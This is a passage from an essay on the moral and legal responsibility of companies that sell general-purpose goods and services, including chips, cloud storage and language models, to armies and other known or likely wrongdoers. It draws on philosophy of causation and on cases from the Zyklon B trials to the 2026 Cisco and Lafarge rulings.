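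But they agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas also defends degrees of causation in *Causation comes in degrees* (2021), and later wrote *Moral Responsibility is Not Proportionate to Causal Responsibility*. So even philosophers who think causal contributions vary in size give little support to setting blame in proportion to them. It is still reasonable to say that the summary mattered more to the strike than the fuel did, but giving the model supplier exactly a quarter of the blame would be false precision.

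Another common idea is that a contribution weakens with distance. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Beebee and Kaiserman discuss, held that a cause loses strength in proportion to the number of events between it and its effect. This would reduce the microcontroller maker's contribution, since its chip passed through a distributor, a reseller and the drone's builder before reaching the army. But there is no fixed way to count events. A burning fuse could count as one event or a thousand, depending on how finely one divides it.

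Beebee and Kaiserman add two cases in which the count seems irrelevant. In the first, someone plants a bomb under a house and lights a very slow fuse, which burns for days before the bomb kills the occupant. In the second, the fuse goes out almost at once, but lightning strikes the bomb seconds later and sets it off. Lighting the fuse seems to contribute more to the death in the first case, even though the death comes days later. The slow fuse was very likely to kill the occupant, whereas the lightning was an extraordinary coincidence.

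Moore later treated the number of steps as only a rough guide. Each step usually has other causes, so an early cause's share shrinks with each step. In his example, the dryness of a match is 20 percent of the cause of its lighting, which is 40 percent of the cause of its being dropped. The drop is 40 percent of the cause of its entering a beaker, which is 50 percent of the cause of an explosion. Multiplying these figures makes the dryness 1.6 percent of the cause of the explosion. But this method needs a percentage for each step, and Moore acknowledged that he had no theory of where the percentages come from.

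Lepora and Goodin count only the choices and chance events in a causal chain instead of every event, which is more useful for judging suppliers. Each time someone else decides what to do with a chip, it may go somewhere harmless. If a company routed its sales through three extra resellers who all passed everything on to the same army, the chain would be longer but the company's contribution would be no smaller.

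### "Someone else would have sold it"

In September 2014 the Hong Kong police used tear gas against peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British company had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought tear gas from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this defence the inconsequence argument. On this argument, a sale to an oppressive regime can be permissible if another seller would have made it anyway, because the regime's victims are then no worse off. People had earlier used it to defend arms sales to apartheid South Africa.

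The argument seems even stronger for general-purpose goods. Most armies could easily replace one brand of microcontroller with another, and if an AI company refuses a military customer, a rival may soon take its place.

#### A redundant contribution is still a contribution

Katz argues that people can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man named Chen, all the rocks hit him at the same moment, and ten would have been enough to kill him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes and no single one was necessary. If only necessary acts were causes, nobody would have caused Chen's death. Katz thinks it is much more plausible that everyone who threw a rock contributed to his death and acted wrongly.

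The NESS test supports this. If a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it, no single vote is necessary. But each vote is a necessary part of a set of three that is just enough to pass the motion, so all four votes are causes.

A replaceable supplier has a weaker excuse than these voters, because all four of them actually voted, while only one company's chip was in the drone. The chips that rivals might have sold contributed nothing. Rivals' willingness to sell means only that another chip would have caused the strike if this one had not. Katz's point does not depend on the product, so it applies to chips and cloud storage as much as to tear gas.

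Katz also uses Lepora and Goodin's idea of a potentially essential act, one that could have made the difference if things had gone slightly differently. If most of the rocks had missed Chen, each one that hit him would have mattered. An army with two suppliers is similarly safer than an army with one, because it can keep fighting if the first runs out of stock or stops selling. Each supplier therefore protects the army against losing the other, even though it can truthfully say that the army could have managed without it.

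The contribution may still be small. Katz describes Mark Budolfson's example of a manufacturer that makes 20,000 shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. It would increase production only if monthly sales reached 18,000, which has never happened. The chance that one extra purchase will have any effect is therefore far less than one in 18,000. Stockpiles could similarly protect an army from one supplier's refusal. But a refusal by the only knife shop in town would make it much harder for a violent customer to get a knife.

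On Beebee and Kaiserman's measure, replaceability reduces a supplier's share but does not eliminate it. In the first version of the strike, the order's probability of 0.8 depended on the drone's builder being able to find a suitable chip easily. If only one company made such a chip, the order by itself would be much less likely to lead to a strike, with a probability of perhaps 0.2, and the summary's probability might fall to 0.1. If the microcontroller's probability stayed at 0.1, its share would rise from 0.08 to 0.25.

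It would be odd if blame fell in the same way. Each of ten companies willing to supply the army would then be less to blame than a single willing company, simply because the other nine were willing too. Katz notes that a world in which everyone makes only small contributions to wrongdoing is worse than one in which people refuse. The presence of rivals is a good reason to doubt how much one company's refusal would achieve, but a poor reason to think better of a company that sells.

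#### Whether the seller can know that it makes no difference

Christensen distinguishes two versions of the inconsequence argument. In the retrospective version, a sale was permissible because it turned out to make no difference. In the prospective version, a sale is permissible because the seller reasonably expects it to make no difference.

The retrospective version excuses people who were merely lucky. In one of Christensen's cases, an exporter sees strong evidence that no rival is offering the same weapons in the same quantities or at the same price. The exporter sells anyway and later learns that a rival was offering them. In another case, an official approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale made no difference. Neither sale caused more harm than would have happened without it, but both people ignored a serious risk to others.

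The prospective version avoids this problem but requires a lot of information. The seller has to know how much the customer wants and when, whether rivals can deliver it in time, whether their governments will allow the export, and what they will charge. Price matters because an additional seller can lower the price of weapons. If Britain undercuts the United States in selling arms to Bahrain, for example, the Bahraini government can spend the savings on more weapons or on something else. If a regime spends some of its money on its citizens' needs, the savings might even do some good.

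Hammond's government could hardly have known the answers for its later sales. In July 2015 it issued an open licence that let a British company sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Christensen notes that such licences leave no record of the value of what is sold. A government that does not know how much it has allowed a company to export cannot claim to know that the exports made no difference. The same objection applies to a chipmaker that sells through distributors and never asks who the buyers are. It may be right that its chips are replaceable, but it cannot know whether a customer it has never heard of could have replaced them.

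Christensen thinks arms sellers should presume a sale will make a difference unless they have evidence that it will not. One reason is that people buy weapons to affect others, whereas they buy a pizza or a novel mainly for its effect on themselves. Another is that customers usually choose a particular seller because it offers something better or cheaper. The first reason is weak for microcontrollers and cloud storage, which most customers buy for peaceful purposes. The second applies to almost any product, but it is stronger for a language model that does a task better than its rivals than for a standard chip that five companies make to the same specification.

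A supplier of general-purpose goods may also have little effect on the price that armies pay. Microcontrollers, for example, are cheap largely because manufacturers of washing machines and cars buy so many of them, so armies would pay about the same if one company refused to sell to them. If making a product cheaper for an army were enough to make a sale wrong, it would also be wrong to sell chips to washing-machine manufacturers, which few people believe. A seller that gives an army a special discount is different because it directly lowers the price for that army.

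When a supplier is replaced, the delay often matters more than the price. In the invented case, the force could have moved its data to another cloud company within weeks, but not in time for Thursday's strike. If the first company had cut off the intelligence unit a few days before the strike, the analyst might have had no messages to send to the model, and the families might have left the school before the unit recovered. A supplier that relies on the inconsequence argument has to show that a rival would have filled the gap in time, which is harder than showing that rivals exist.

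#### Profiting from someone else's misfortune

The inconsequence argument appeals mostly to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Deontologists think an action can be wrong even if it makes the outcome no worse, but some of them also care whether it made a difference. In an example by Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller named Jim shoots one. Many deontologists think Jim may do it, partly because the villager he shoots would have died anyway. Victor Tadros changes the case so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim jellybeans to do the killing. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, but it is plainly wrong for him to do so.

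Christensen points out a difference between selling arms and killing for jellybeans, which can look alike. Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, while many arms exporters want only to be paid. If rebels destroyed the weapons just after delivery, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded.

Christensen therefore sketches a different deontological reply, which is that the exporter disrespects the victims by treating their vulnerability as an opportunity for gain. A funeral director also makes money from other people's misfortune, but by making it easier to bear, whereas the arms exporter does so by helping the people who cause it.

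This reply applies to only some general-purpose suppliers. The microcontroller maker would have earned just as much if the chip had gone into a washing machine, so its profit did not depend on anyone being at the army's mercy. The cloud company's profit came partly from the unit's intelligence work, and the more the unit stored, the more storage the company could rent to it. After the newspaper reported that some of the targets were unlawful, the company was knowingly earning money from work that endangered civilians. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, goes further and argues that war profiteers can be liable even if they don't contribute to an unjust war.

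#### Insults that add up

Christensen's main reply, meant to persuade consequentialists, relies on what Christensen calls expressed harm. People suffer this harm when they reasonably take someone's conduct to mean that their interests do not matter, even if that person does not think so. In one example, Carol declines a colleague's birthday invitation because she will be on holiday. Two of Carol's friends from church have just been suspended from work for making homophobic remarks to this colleague, who reasonably takes the refusal as a homophobic snub. The colleague is hurt even though Carol meant no harm, and Carol can put things right by explaining and suggesting another time to meet.

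People living under an oppressive regime may likewise feel insulted when a foreign government offers to arm it. Even if that government has privately decided to sell only when it expects the sale to make no difference, the victims cannot know this and have little reason to assume it. Britain invites representatives of governments such as Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to an arms fair in London every two years. Only one country can make a given sale, but many can offer tear gas at the same time, and each offer is a further insult. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* calls the expressive harms of offers "not substitutive, but additive". A consequentialist therefore cannot say that an additional willing seller makes no difference.

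One objection is that governments could avoid the insult by keeping their offers secret. Christensen answers that the arms trade needs more transparency for other reasons, including exposing corruption. A government could better prevent the insult by doing something that shows real concern for the victims. After selling the tear gas, for example, Britain could have given a large share of the proceeds to Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement.

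The reply succeeds on its own terms, but the harm it identifies is minor compared with the harm weapons do. Survivors of the strike on the school would have suffered much worse than an insult. Christensen accepts that an expressed harm does not settle whether a sale is wrong, because the sale might also do good that outweighs it.

For general-purpose goods, expressed harm depends on whether the supplier is dealing with a particular customer. A microcontroller maker offers its chips to anyone, and people in the border district could not reasonably take this as a message about their lives. The cloud company had a contract with the defence ministry and kept serving the intelligence unit for eight months after the newspaper's report. Residents who read the report could reasonably conclude that the company did not care what happened to them. If three rival companies had publicly competed to take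 over the contract during those months, residents could reasonably have thought the same of all three, even though only one could have won it.

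## Selling ordinary goods to a known wrongdoer

In the hypothetical strike, the cloud company kept serving the intelligence unit for eight months after the newspaper's report. It charged the usual price and did not want anyone to be attacked. Criminal lawyers call this neutral assistance, meaning ordinary commercial conduct that helps a crime without aiming to. Courts have tried such cases since 1946 and still disagree about when the seller is guilty.

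Hajdin (2024), in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, gives neutral assistance two features: the seller acts for profit and sells through its everyday channels, without customizing the product or making any special effort for the criminal. The goods can be deadly. A licensed dealer who sells rifles to an army at the market price is giving neutral assistance even if the army later commits crimes with them. Assistance is not neutral when a smuggler sells the same army ordinary computer chips under false papers.

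### A screwdriver for a burglar

German criminal lawyers have long debated whether a shopkeeper is criminally liable for selling a screwdriver to a customer he knows will use it to break into a house. Germany's criminal code punishes aiding a crime, which includes giving material help, so on a literal reading the sale is a crime. But selling screwdrivers is a hardware shop's ordinary business, and the burglar could buy one elsewhere.

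Günther Jakobs based the seller's liability on social roles. A shopkeeper's role is to sell tools to people who pay for them, and the customer alone is responsible for what he then does with them, provided that the sale makes sense without the crime. The seller becomes liable when he adapts the sale to the crime, for example by grinding a screwdriver to fit a particular lock. Claus Roxin gave more weight to the seller's knowledge. If the shopkeeper knows that the customer wants the screwdriver for a burglary, the sale is no longer an everyday act and counts as aiding. If the shopkeeper only thinks a burglary is possible, he may trust the customer to obey the law, unless the customer is recognizably bent on crime.

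German courts take a view close to Roxin's. According to Hajdin, they ask whether the seller acted in "solidarity" with the criminal, which doesn't require sympathy. It is enough that the seller knew the help would further the crime, or that the criminal was clearly inclined to commit one and the seller expected this and helped anyway.

Jakobs's rule is easy for shopkeepers to follow, but it would acquit Bahani, who sold a knife to a man plainly about to go on a stabbing spree. It also depends on people agreeing on what a shopkeeper's role is, and most would say it does not include arming someone who has just announced an attack. Roxin's rule handles Bahani's case better. It is harder to apply to the cloud company, because an intelligence unit also does lawful work and the managers could not tell which files would be used for a crime. Under this rule, they would be guilty only if the newspaper's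 report showed that the unit was recognizably bent on crime.

### What the sellers of poison knew

Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide, and concentration camps first used it to kill lice. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that distributed it: Bruno Tesch, its owner; Karl Weinbacher, his deputy; and Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The defence argued that the firm had supplied the gas to exterminate vermin and that the defendants did not know the SS was murdering people with it. The court found that Tesch and Weinbacher did know, and sentenced both to death.

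The court acquitted Drosihn, who worked on fumigation and did not decide where the gas went. Its legal adviser had told the members that even if Drosihn knew about the murders, he could not be guilty unless he had been able to influence or prevent the supply. Guilt therefore depended on control over the supply as well as knowledge. Tesch had sold a product with a lawful use in the ordinary course of business, but this did not help him.

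Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result in a case involving the same gas. Three directors of the chemical company IG Farben sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, the firm that controlled the production and sale of Zyklon B. The tribunal acquitted them on this charge because the prosecution had not proved that they knew about the murders. Large deliveries to the camps were not proof, since the camps held thousands of people in filthy, crowded barracks and needed a lot of insecticide.

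Quantity mattered much more in the case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used as an additive in textile manufacturing, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. According to Hajdin, a Dutch appeals court found in 2007 that Iraq had no factories equipped to make textile paint or printing ink, so that much thiodiglycol could only have been meant for mustard gas. The court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide. It held that his help did not have to be indispensable, as long as it promoted or facilitated the crime in some way.

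The two cases differ because the camps had a plausible lawful use for large amounts of pesticide, whereas Iraq had none for so much thiodiglycol. Armies have lawful uses for almost any quantity of microcontrollers or storage, so prosecutors will rarely be able to use the size of an order alone to prove what a general-purpose supplier knew. They will need more specific evidence, such as a warning from an employee or a credible report about the customer.

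### Knowledge or purpose

Van Anraat wanted money and had no evident wish to see Kurds gassed, so a court that required him to have acted for the purpose of helping the crime might well have acquitted him. In 2011 an American appeals court applied that standard and ruled against Kurdish victims who had sued Alcolac, a company accused of supplying the same chemical to Iraq.

Under the standard most international tribunals have used, an accomplice must know the essential elements of the crime and that the help will contribute to it, but need not want the crime to happen. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, seems to require more. Its main provision on aiding covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Under a separate provision on helping a group with a common criminal purpose, knowing what the group intends is enough.

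Lawyers disagree about what "purpose" means in the main provision. If the accomplice has to want the crime, nearly every commercial seller is innocent. The criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, whom Hajdin quotes, argues that the accomplice need only want to facilitate what the other person is doing. An arms trader who sells to a dictator to help him use armed force would then be guilty, even if the trader did not want him to use it against civilians. But Weigend would acquit a trader who sells at the regular price and on regular terms, even if the trader knows that crimes will follow. A trader who charged extra because of an embargo, or who supplied weapons designed for killing civilians, would be guilty, since the deal would have been adapted to the crime. This is close to Jakobs's answer to the screwdriver case.

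A purpose requirement protects honest trade, but it also protects the seller who knows exactly what will happen and does not care. Such indifference is sometimes as bad as malice. Tesch would be no less blameworthy if he had hoped that the SS would pay for the gas and then leave it in a warehouse. A knowledge requirement is too broad without some further limit, because it would make an accomplice of the baker who delivers bread to a camp's guards.

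Hajdin thinks knowledge should rarely be hard to prove in cases of mass atrocity, because journalists and human rights groups report atrocities and few perpetrators can keep them secret. This seems too optimistic. A supplier who reads that an army has committed war crimes cannot tell from that which units were responsible or whether they are using its product. The IG Farben directors could have read a great deal about the cruelty of the camps without learning what the gas was for.

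### How much help is a crime

Because the knowledge requirement is easy to meet, courts have needed a second way to exclude ordinary trade. International law requires that the help had a "substantial effect" on the crime, but in practice this excludes almost nobody, even among small suppliers. Hajdin reports that in the case of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, an appeals court for Sierra Leone listed forms of help that courts had treated as substantial. The list included supplying fuel and vehicles, standing guard, burying bodies, and even the professional work of accountants and dentists. National courts can be just as strict. A court in New Mexico convicted someone who had held a thief's baby during the theft, and a German court in 1883 convicted a man who had lent an attacker his smock to keep the attacker's clothes clean.

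In 2013 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried to add a stricter condition. Momčilo Perišić, a senior general in the Yugoslav army, had sent assistance to the Bosnian Serb army, which committed atrocities but was also fighting a war. The judges reasoned that this army was not in itself a criminal organization and that helping its general war effort was not in itself a crime. They acquitted Perišić because his help was not "specifically directed" towards the crimes. The condition mattered most for people far from the scene of the crimes, as nearly all suppliers are.

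Seven months later, the judges in Taylor's appeal held that specific direction was not part of customary international law, and in January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal abandoned it too. The judges in Perišić's case had been responding to a real problem, since armies use the same fuel for lawful and unlawful operations. But their solution came close to requiring purpose, because it is hard to see how a shipment of fuel can be directed at a massacre unless the sender means it to be. It would also have best protected suppliers who helped forces that mixed their crimes with ordinary fighting. The idea still has some support. In a minority opinion at the International Criminal Court in 2014, Judge Van den Wyngaert suggested that it could help to decide when generic contributions are criminal.

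### Weighing the harm against the value of trade

Hajdin proposes to solve the problem by redefining "substantial" so that help has a substantial effect if it does more harm than good. First, Hajdin argues that the law of complicity prohibits any help that affects a crime, however slightly, by changing how it happens or making it more likely. Supplying weapons that stay in a warehouse can count, because a killer with reserves is more dangerous. Second, prohibited help is wrongful only if nothing justifies it, just as hitting someone is not wrongful if it was self-defence. Third, the justification for neutral assistance is the social value of people cooperating with one another.

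Hajdin imagines a charity that sends food to the population of a country that is attacking another. Each delivery makes the aggression worse by two points on a scale of one to ten. The world may still tolerate or even encourage the deliveries, because letting the population starve would be worse. The food has a serious effect on the war, but not a substantial one in Hajdin's sense.

Hajdin then distinguishes four kinds of sale, in all of which the seller knows about the buyer's crimes and is interested only in profit.

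| Goods | Clear evidence that they were used in the crimes or made the criminals more efficient | No clear evidence of this |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, such as weapons or poison gas | Very hard to justify | Justified if the help mattered little or its benefits outweigh the harm |
| Generic, such as trucks, computers or money | Justified if the help mattered little or its benefits outweigh the harm | Presumed justified, but the seller must stop once it becomes evident that the goods significantly help |

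#### Dangerous materials

Tesch and van Anraat belong in the first row. In Hajdin's view, neither an export licence nor the routine nature of a sale excuses a seller of dangerous goods. Some cases are still hard. Sending weapons to a country defending itself against invasion may be right even if that country commits some war crimes with them. Hajdin reaches the opposite conclusion about British and American support for the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen. That war killed more than 150,000 people and destroyed hospitals and schools, and Hajdin thinks this harm clearly outweighs any benefit to counterterrorism or national security.

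#### Generic goods and services

American courts have treated generic goods much more leniently. In 2009 a federal court in New York considered claims that several multinational companies had helped South Africa's apartheid government. The court was willing to treat specialized military vehicles and customized computer systems as substantial help, but not ordinary cars, trucks and computers. It said that selling equipment that improves an arms manufacturer's logistics is "merely doing business with a bad actor."

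The Nuremberg tribunals disagreed about whether it was a crime to supply a known wrongdoer with money, the most generic good. One convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick, who had given large sums to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Flick's lawyers said the money was for cultural purposes, but the judges did not believe that Himmler could have spent a million Reichsmarks a year on culture. Another tribunal acquitted Karl Rasche, a director of the Dresdner Bank, over the bank's large loans to SS enterprises. It found that Rasche must have known how the SS would use the money, but compared him to someone who sells materials to a builder, knowing that the house will serve an unlawful purpose. The tribunal thought such a sale might be immoral, but did not think it was a crime.

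The difference was that Flick had made gifts and Rasche had made loans in the course of business. Hajdin rejects this distinction because a loan can help someone commit a crime as much as a gift can. The same objection applies to the New York court's distinction between trucks and military vehicles, since an army with plenty of guns but no transport may gain more from the trucks. Hajdin presumes that supplying food and medical supplies is legitimate even if they strengthen the recipient. For vehicles, fuel, technology and money, a court would have to compare the harm with the benefits.

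#### Continuing business

A series of sales can be worse than any single sale. In *Doe v. Nestlé*, plaintiffs said that as children they had been abducted from Mali and enslaved on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. They accused Nestlé and Cargill of helping the farmers by buying their cocoa over many years and giving them money, supplies and training. A federal court in California dismissed the claim in 2010, noting that nobody had accused the companies of supplying the guns and whips that the farmers used on the children, or of teaching the farmers to use them.

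Hajdin thinks the court missed how the parts of the relationship worked together. Buying cocoa after a crime does not help to commit that crime, but the promise of buying again next season gives a farmer a reason to go on using slaves. Clothing and farm supplies, considered alone, might ease the children's lives, but they also helped to keep the farms running.

This part of the theory applies well to the cloud company, which provided storage as a continuing service and billed the ministry regularly. Each month that the company kept providing the service after the newspaper's report, it signalled that the unit could carry on as before. A hosted language model is also a continuing service.

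### Problems with the balance

Hajdin is right that neither the type of product nor how routine a sale is can settle whether the sale was wrong. It is much less clear which factors a court should count for and against the seller.

Hajdin's list of benefits includes the free flow of goods in world markets. As with any product's good uses, a court should count only what would be lost by refusing the particular buyer. If it counted the whole value of world trade as a benefit of one sale of trucks, it could justify selling trucks to almost anyone. Refusing to supply one murderous army would leave world trade as it was, and usually very little is lost when the seller can tell the wrongdoer from its other customers.

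The harm has to be measured in the same way. The death toll in Yemen shows how terrible the war was, but not how many of the deaths British and American support caused. But once a court asks what difference the help made, the seller can reply that someone else would have provided it. Hajdin even accepts that a gun merchant may prevent some harm by taking business away from less scrupulous dealers. Gardner would allow this defence only to someone who sells arms in order to prevent worse sales. That would make the seller's motives important again, although Hajdin had hoped to judge the sale mainly by its effects.

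It also matters who receives the benefits. Cheap cocoa makes chocolate slightly cheaper for millions of people, and if a court added up these small pleasures, they might outweigh the suffering of a few hundred enslaved children. Few people would accept that result, and Hajdin surely would not, but the theory does not rule it out. The convincing examples all involve food, medicine or peace, which suggests that a benefit should count only if it meets a need roughly as serious as the harm.

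Sellers would also struggle to predict the verdict. A company cannot easily guess how judges will weigh economic growth against torture, whereas a shopkeeper can understand a rule against adapting tools for burglars. Hajdin criticizes the American courts' reasoning in the cases about generic goods but does not say that they should have reached different results. If a legal scholar with years to study the facts is unsure, an export manager will not do better. Prosecutors have to prove a substantial effect, so they would also have to prove that a sale did more harm than good, although the seller usually knows much more about the good it did. It would be fairer to treat the benefits as a defence for the seller to raise.

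The balance helps a company decide what to do more than it helps a court decide whom to imprison. The cloud company's managers could have asked what the ministry would lose if they cut off only the unit named in the newspaper and kept serving everyone else. Like the model supplier, they could have claimed that their service helped the unit spare civilians, but the newspaper's report would have weakened that claim too.

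### Cisco and the right to sue

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* in June 2026, after fifteen years of litigation. The plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. They said that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, had built a large part of a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, and had thereby helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them.

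The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco did much more than sell routers to the police. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers could not build the system themselves, and Cisco campaigned for the contract by promising to tailor its technology to the persecution. Cisco allegedly referred to Falun Gong members as "viruses" in internal files. The complaint also alleged that engineers working in the United States then designed tools that analysed patterns of internet use to identify individual followers, and maintained and upgraded them for years. No court has tried these claims. The judges assumed they were true to decide whether the case could go ahead.

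Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, says by contrast that the company sold networking hardware and software to Chinese police agencies lawfully, under US Commerce Department rules. If that is all Cisco did, this is a typical case of neutral assistance. But if the plaintiffs are right, Cisco's help was not neutral, and even Jakobs would not excuse it, because Cisco would be like a shopkeeper who designed the screwdriver for the burglary. Perišić was acquitted because his help did not meet a strict condition, but on the plaintiffs' account Cisco's probably would have met it.

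The U.S. Supreme Court did not choose between these accounts. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. The Court held, six to three, that the statute only gives courts the power to hear such claims and that judges may not use it to create new rights to sue. In her majority opinion, Justice Barrett argued mainly that creating such rights is a job for Congress and that these lawsuits interfere with foreign policy. Since the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the violations themselves, they had no right to sue over aiding them either.

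One plaintiff also relied on a 1991 law that allows victims to sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The majority held that this word does not cover people who merely help a torturer. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who dissented on the older law, agreed with that result. Justice Sotomayor argued that a company that equips a torture chamber does subject the people tortured there to torture.

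In dissent, Sotomayor wrote that the older law had long allowed some suits of this kind and that the majority had overruled a 2004 precedent without admitting it. Sotomayor also pointed out that Cisco had not disputed before the Supreme Court that international law prohibits aiding torture. The company contested whether American judges should hear the claim.

The ruling therefore does not settle the moral question. Under the same rule, a foreigner could not use the 1789 law to sue someone who had personally committed genocide, but that does not make genocide permissible. Three weeks after the decision, the military contractor CACI (2026) cited the Cisco ruling in asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it. The judgment concerned allegations that its employees had conspired with American soldiers who tortured detainees in Iraq. CACI could use the same argument as Cisco, which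 sold network equipment from California, because the argument does not depend on what either company did.

### Lafarge's payments in Syria

Two months earlier, on 13 April 2026, a Paris court that had examined Lafarge's conduct in detail convicted the cement maker of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), Lafarge bought an unfinished cement plant in north-eastern Syria in 2007 and kept it open after civil war broke out. In 2012 it evacuated its foreign staff but left its Syrian employees to run the plant. In 2013 and 2014 it paid nearly 5.6 million euros to three armed groups, including Islamic State, so that workers and raw materials could get through.

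Among other excuses, the defendants said they had not known about the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The presiding judge answered that nobody could have been unaware of Islamic State's atrocities, and cited the genocide of the Yazidis. The genocide is a weaker example than it looks, because it began in August 2014 and the plant closed the following month. But one former executive had called Islamic State's members "hardcore" terrorists.

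The court also rejected the defence's claims that the groups had extorted the money and that Lafarge had stayed open for its employees' sake. Syrian employees had described snipers and kidnappings, and said they were threatened with dismissal if they did not come to work. The payments had bought Lafarge passes for its trucks and relief from Turkish competitors. Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026) reports that the court called the arrangement a "commercial partnership" with Islamic State.

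The court sentenced Lafarge's former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five. It fined the company 1.125 million euros, the maximum for financing terrorism and about a fifth of what Lafarge had paid the groups. It also jointly fined the company and four former executives 4.57 million euros for breaking sanctions. Lawyers for several defendants said they would appeal.

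Lafarge was convicted for paying armed groups, not for selling them cement, and financing terrorism is a separate offence from complicity in the killings that followed. French investigators are still examining whether the company was complicit in crimes against humanity. Even so, the judges' reasoning is hard to reconcile with Rasche's acquittal. Like Rasche, Lafarge's managers were pursuing ordinary business aims, but the court treated the profit motive as part of what was wrong with the payments. It also stressed that the managers were free to close the plant once they learned what the groups were demanding. The cloud company had the same freedom to withdraw for eight months, and its staff were not being threatened.

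## Selling to everyone when some buyers will do harm

Lafarge's managers knew which armed groups they were paying. Most general-purpose suppliers, by contrast, can be sure that some customers will do harm but cannot tell which ones.

Suppose a company sells a million pairs of bolt cutters, and one pair in every 10,000 is used in a burglary. The company should expect about a hundred burglaries, and if the buyers act independently, at least one is virtually certain. Yet any given customer is 99.99 percent likely to be honest. The company has statistical knowledge (it knows how often buyers misuse the product) but lacks particular knowledge (it doesn't know that a particular buyer will misuse it).

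Now suppose a man asks a shopkeeper which cutters will open the lock on his neighbour's garage. Selling to him adds only one burglary to the expected hundred, but most people would blame the seller more for that one than for all the others. This is probably because the seller can prevent it by turning away one dishonest customer. To prevent the other hundred by refusing to sell, the company would also have to turn away 999,900 honest ones. Greater certainty cannot be the reason, because it was already certain that there would be burglaries.

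It would also be odd to blame the company just for being large enough to be certain that it will equip some burglars. If 10,000 independent shops each sold a hundred pairs, each shop would have about a 1 percent chance of equipping a burglar. Merging the shops into one chain would turn each shop's small risk into a certainty for the chain, but there would still be about a hundred burglaries. People can reasonably expect more of a chain, though, because it can notice patterns that a small shop would miss and has more resources to act on them.

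### The sale, the missing precautions, or nothing

Suppose a company sells a million bolt cutters, and a hundred are used in burglaries that each do $2,000 of damage. The total is $200,000, or 20 cents for each pair sold. Honest buyers surely gain more than that, so it is hard to object to the sales. If each misuse killed someone instead, a hundred people would die so that others could cut chains more easily. The company should then stop selling the cutters, unless they also met some equally serious need, such as freeing people from wrecked cars. The rate of misuse is therefore little help in deciding whether to sell a product until we know what harm the misuse does and what the product is good for.

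Now suppose that shops could deter half the burglars by asking every buyer for identification, at a cost of 5 cents a sale. The company would spend $50,000 to prevent $100,000 of damage. If it skipped the check, it would be to blame for carelessness, even though selling the cutters was acceptable. Nobody could tell which fifty burglaries the check would have prevented, which would be a serious obstacle for a victim suing for negligence. But that uncertainty would not excuse the company morally, because it would have exposed every victim to twice the necessary risk.

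If the company takes every precaution worth taking, it is not to blame for the burglaries that still happen, even though it knew they would. Carmakers likewise know every year that some buyers will do harm with their cars. Suppliers in this position might still owe the victims something, since a duty to repair harm does not always depend on fault.

So when a supplier knows that some buyers will do harm but not which ones, it can usually be blamed only for failing to take precautions. *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) draws on a similar idea from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum. On a strict view, people are responsible only for harms that they both caused and intended. Nissenbaum relaxed both conditions, holding people responsible if their act was one significant cause among several and they failed to take adequate precautions.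 Wolf and colleagues add that people could otherwise easily excuse their carelessness by saying they didn't know the consequences.

In the best-known American cases, courts have mostly considered a more serious accusation, which is that the seller joined in the customer's wrong.

### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s, several suppliers sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers around Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged sixty-eight people with conspiracy, according to the appeals court's opinion in the case. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a decision in the suppliers' favour. It held that a seller who knows the goods will be used to make illegal spirits, but does not know about the distillers' conspiracy, is not a party to it.

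Three years later, Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, argued that this decision protected any seller who merely knew what a customer was doing. The company had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day.

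The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27 percent of the 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were its customers, although doctors could buy from more than 1,350 wholesalers. The company stopped advertising lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering large discounts on smaller lots. It once enclosed a red sticker with a letter to Tate, suggesting that he stock up to get the discount, and three days later he ordered another thousand tablets.

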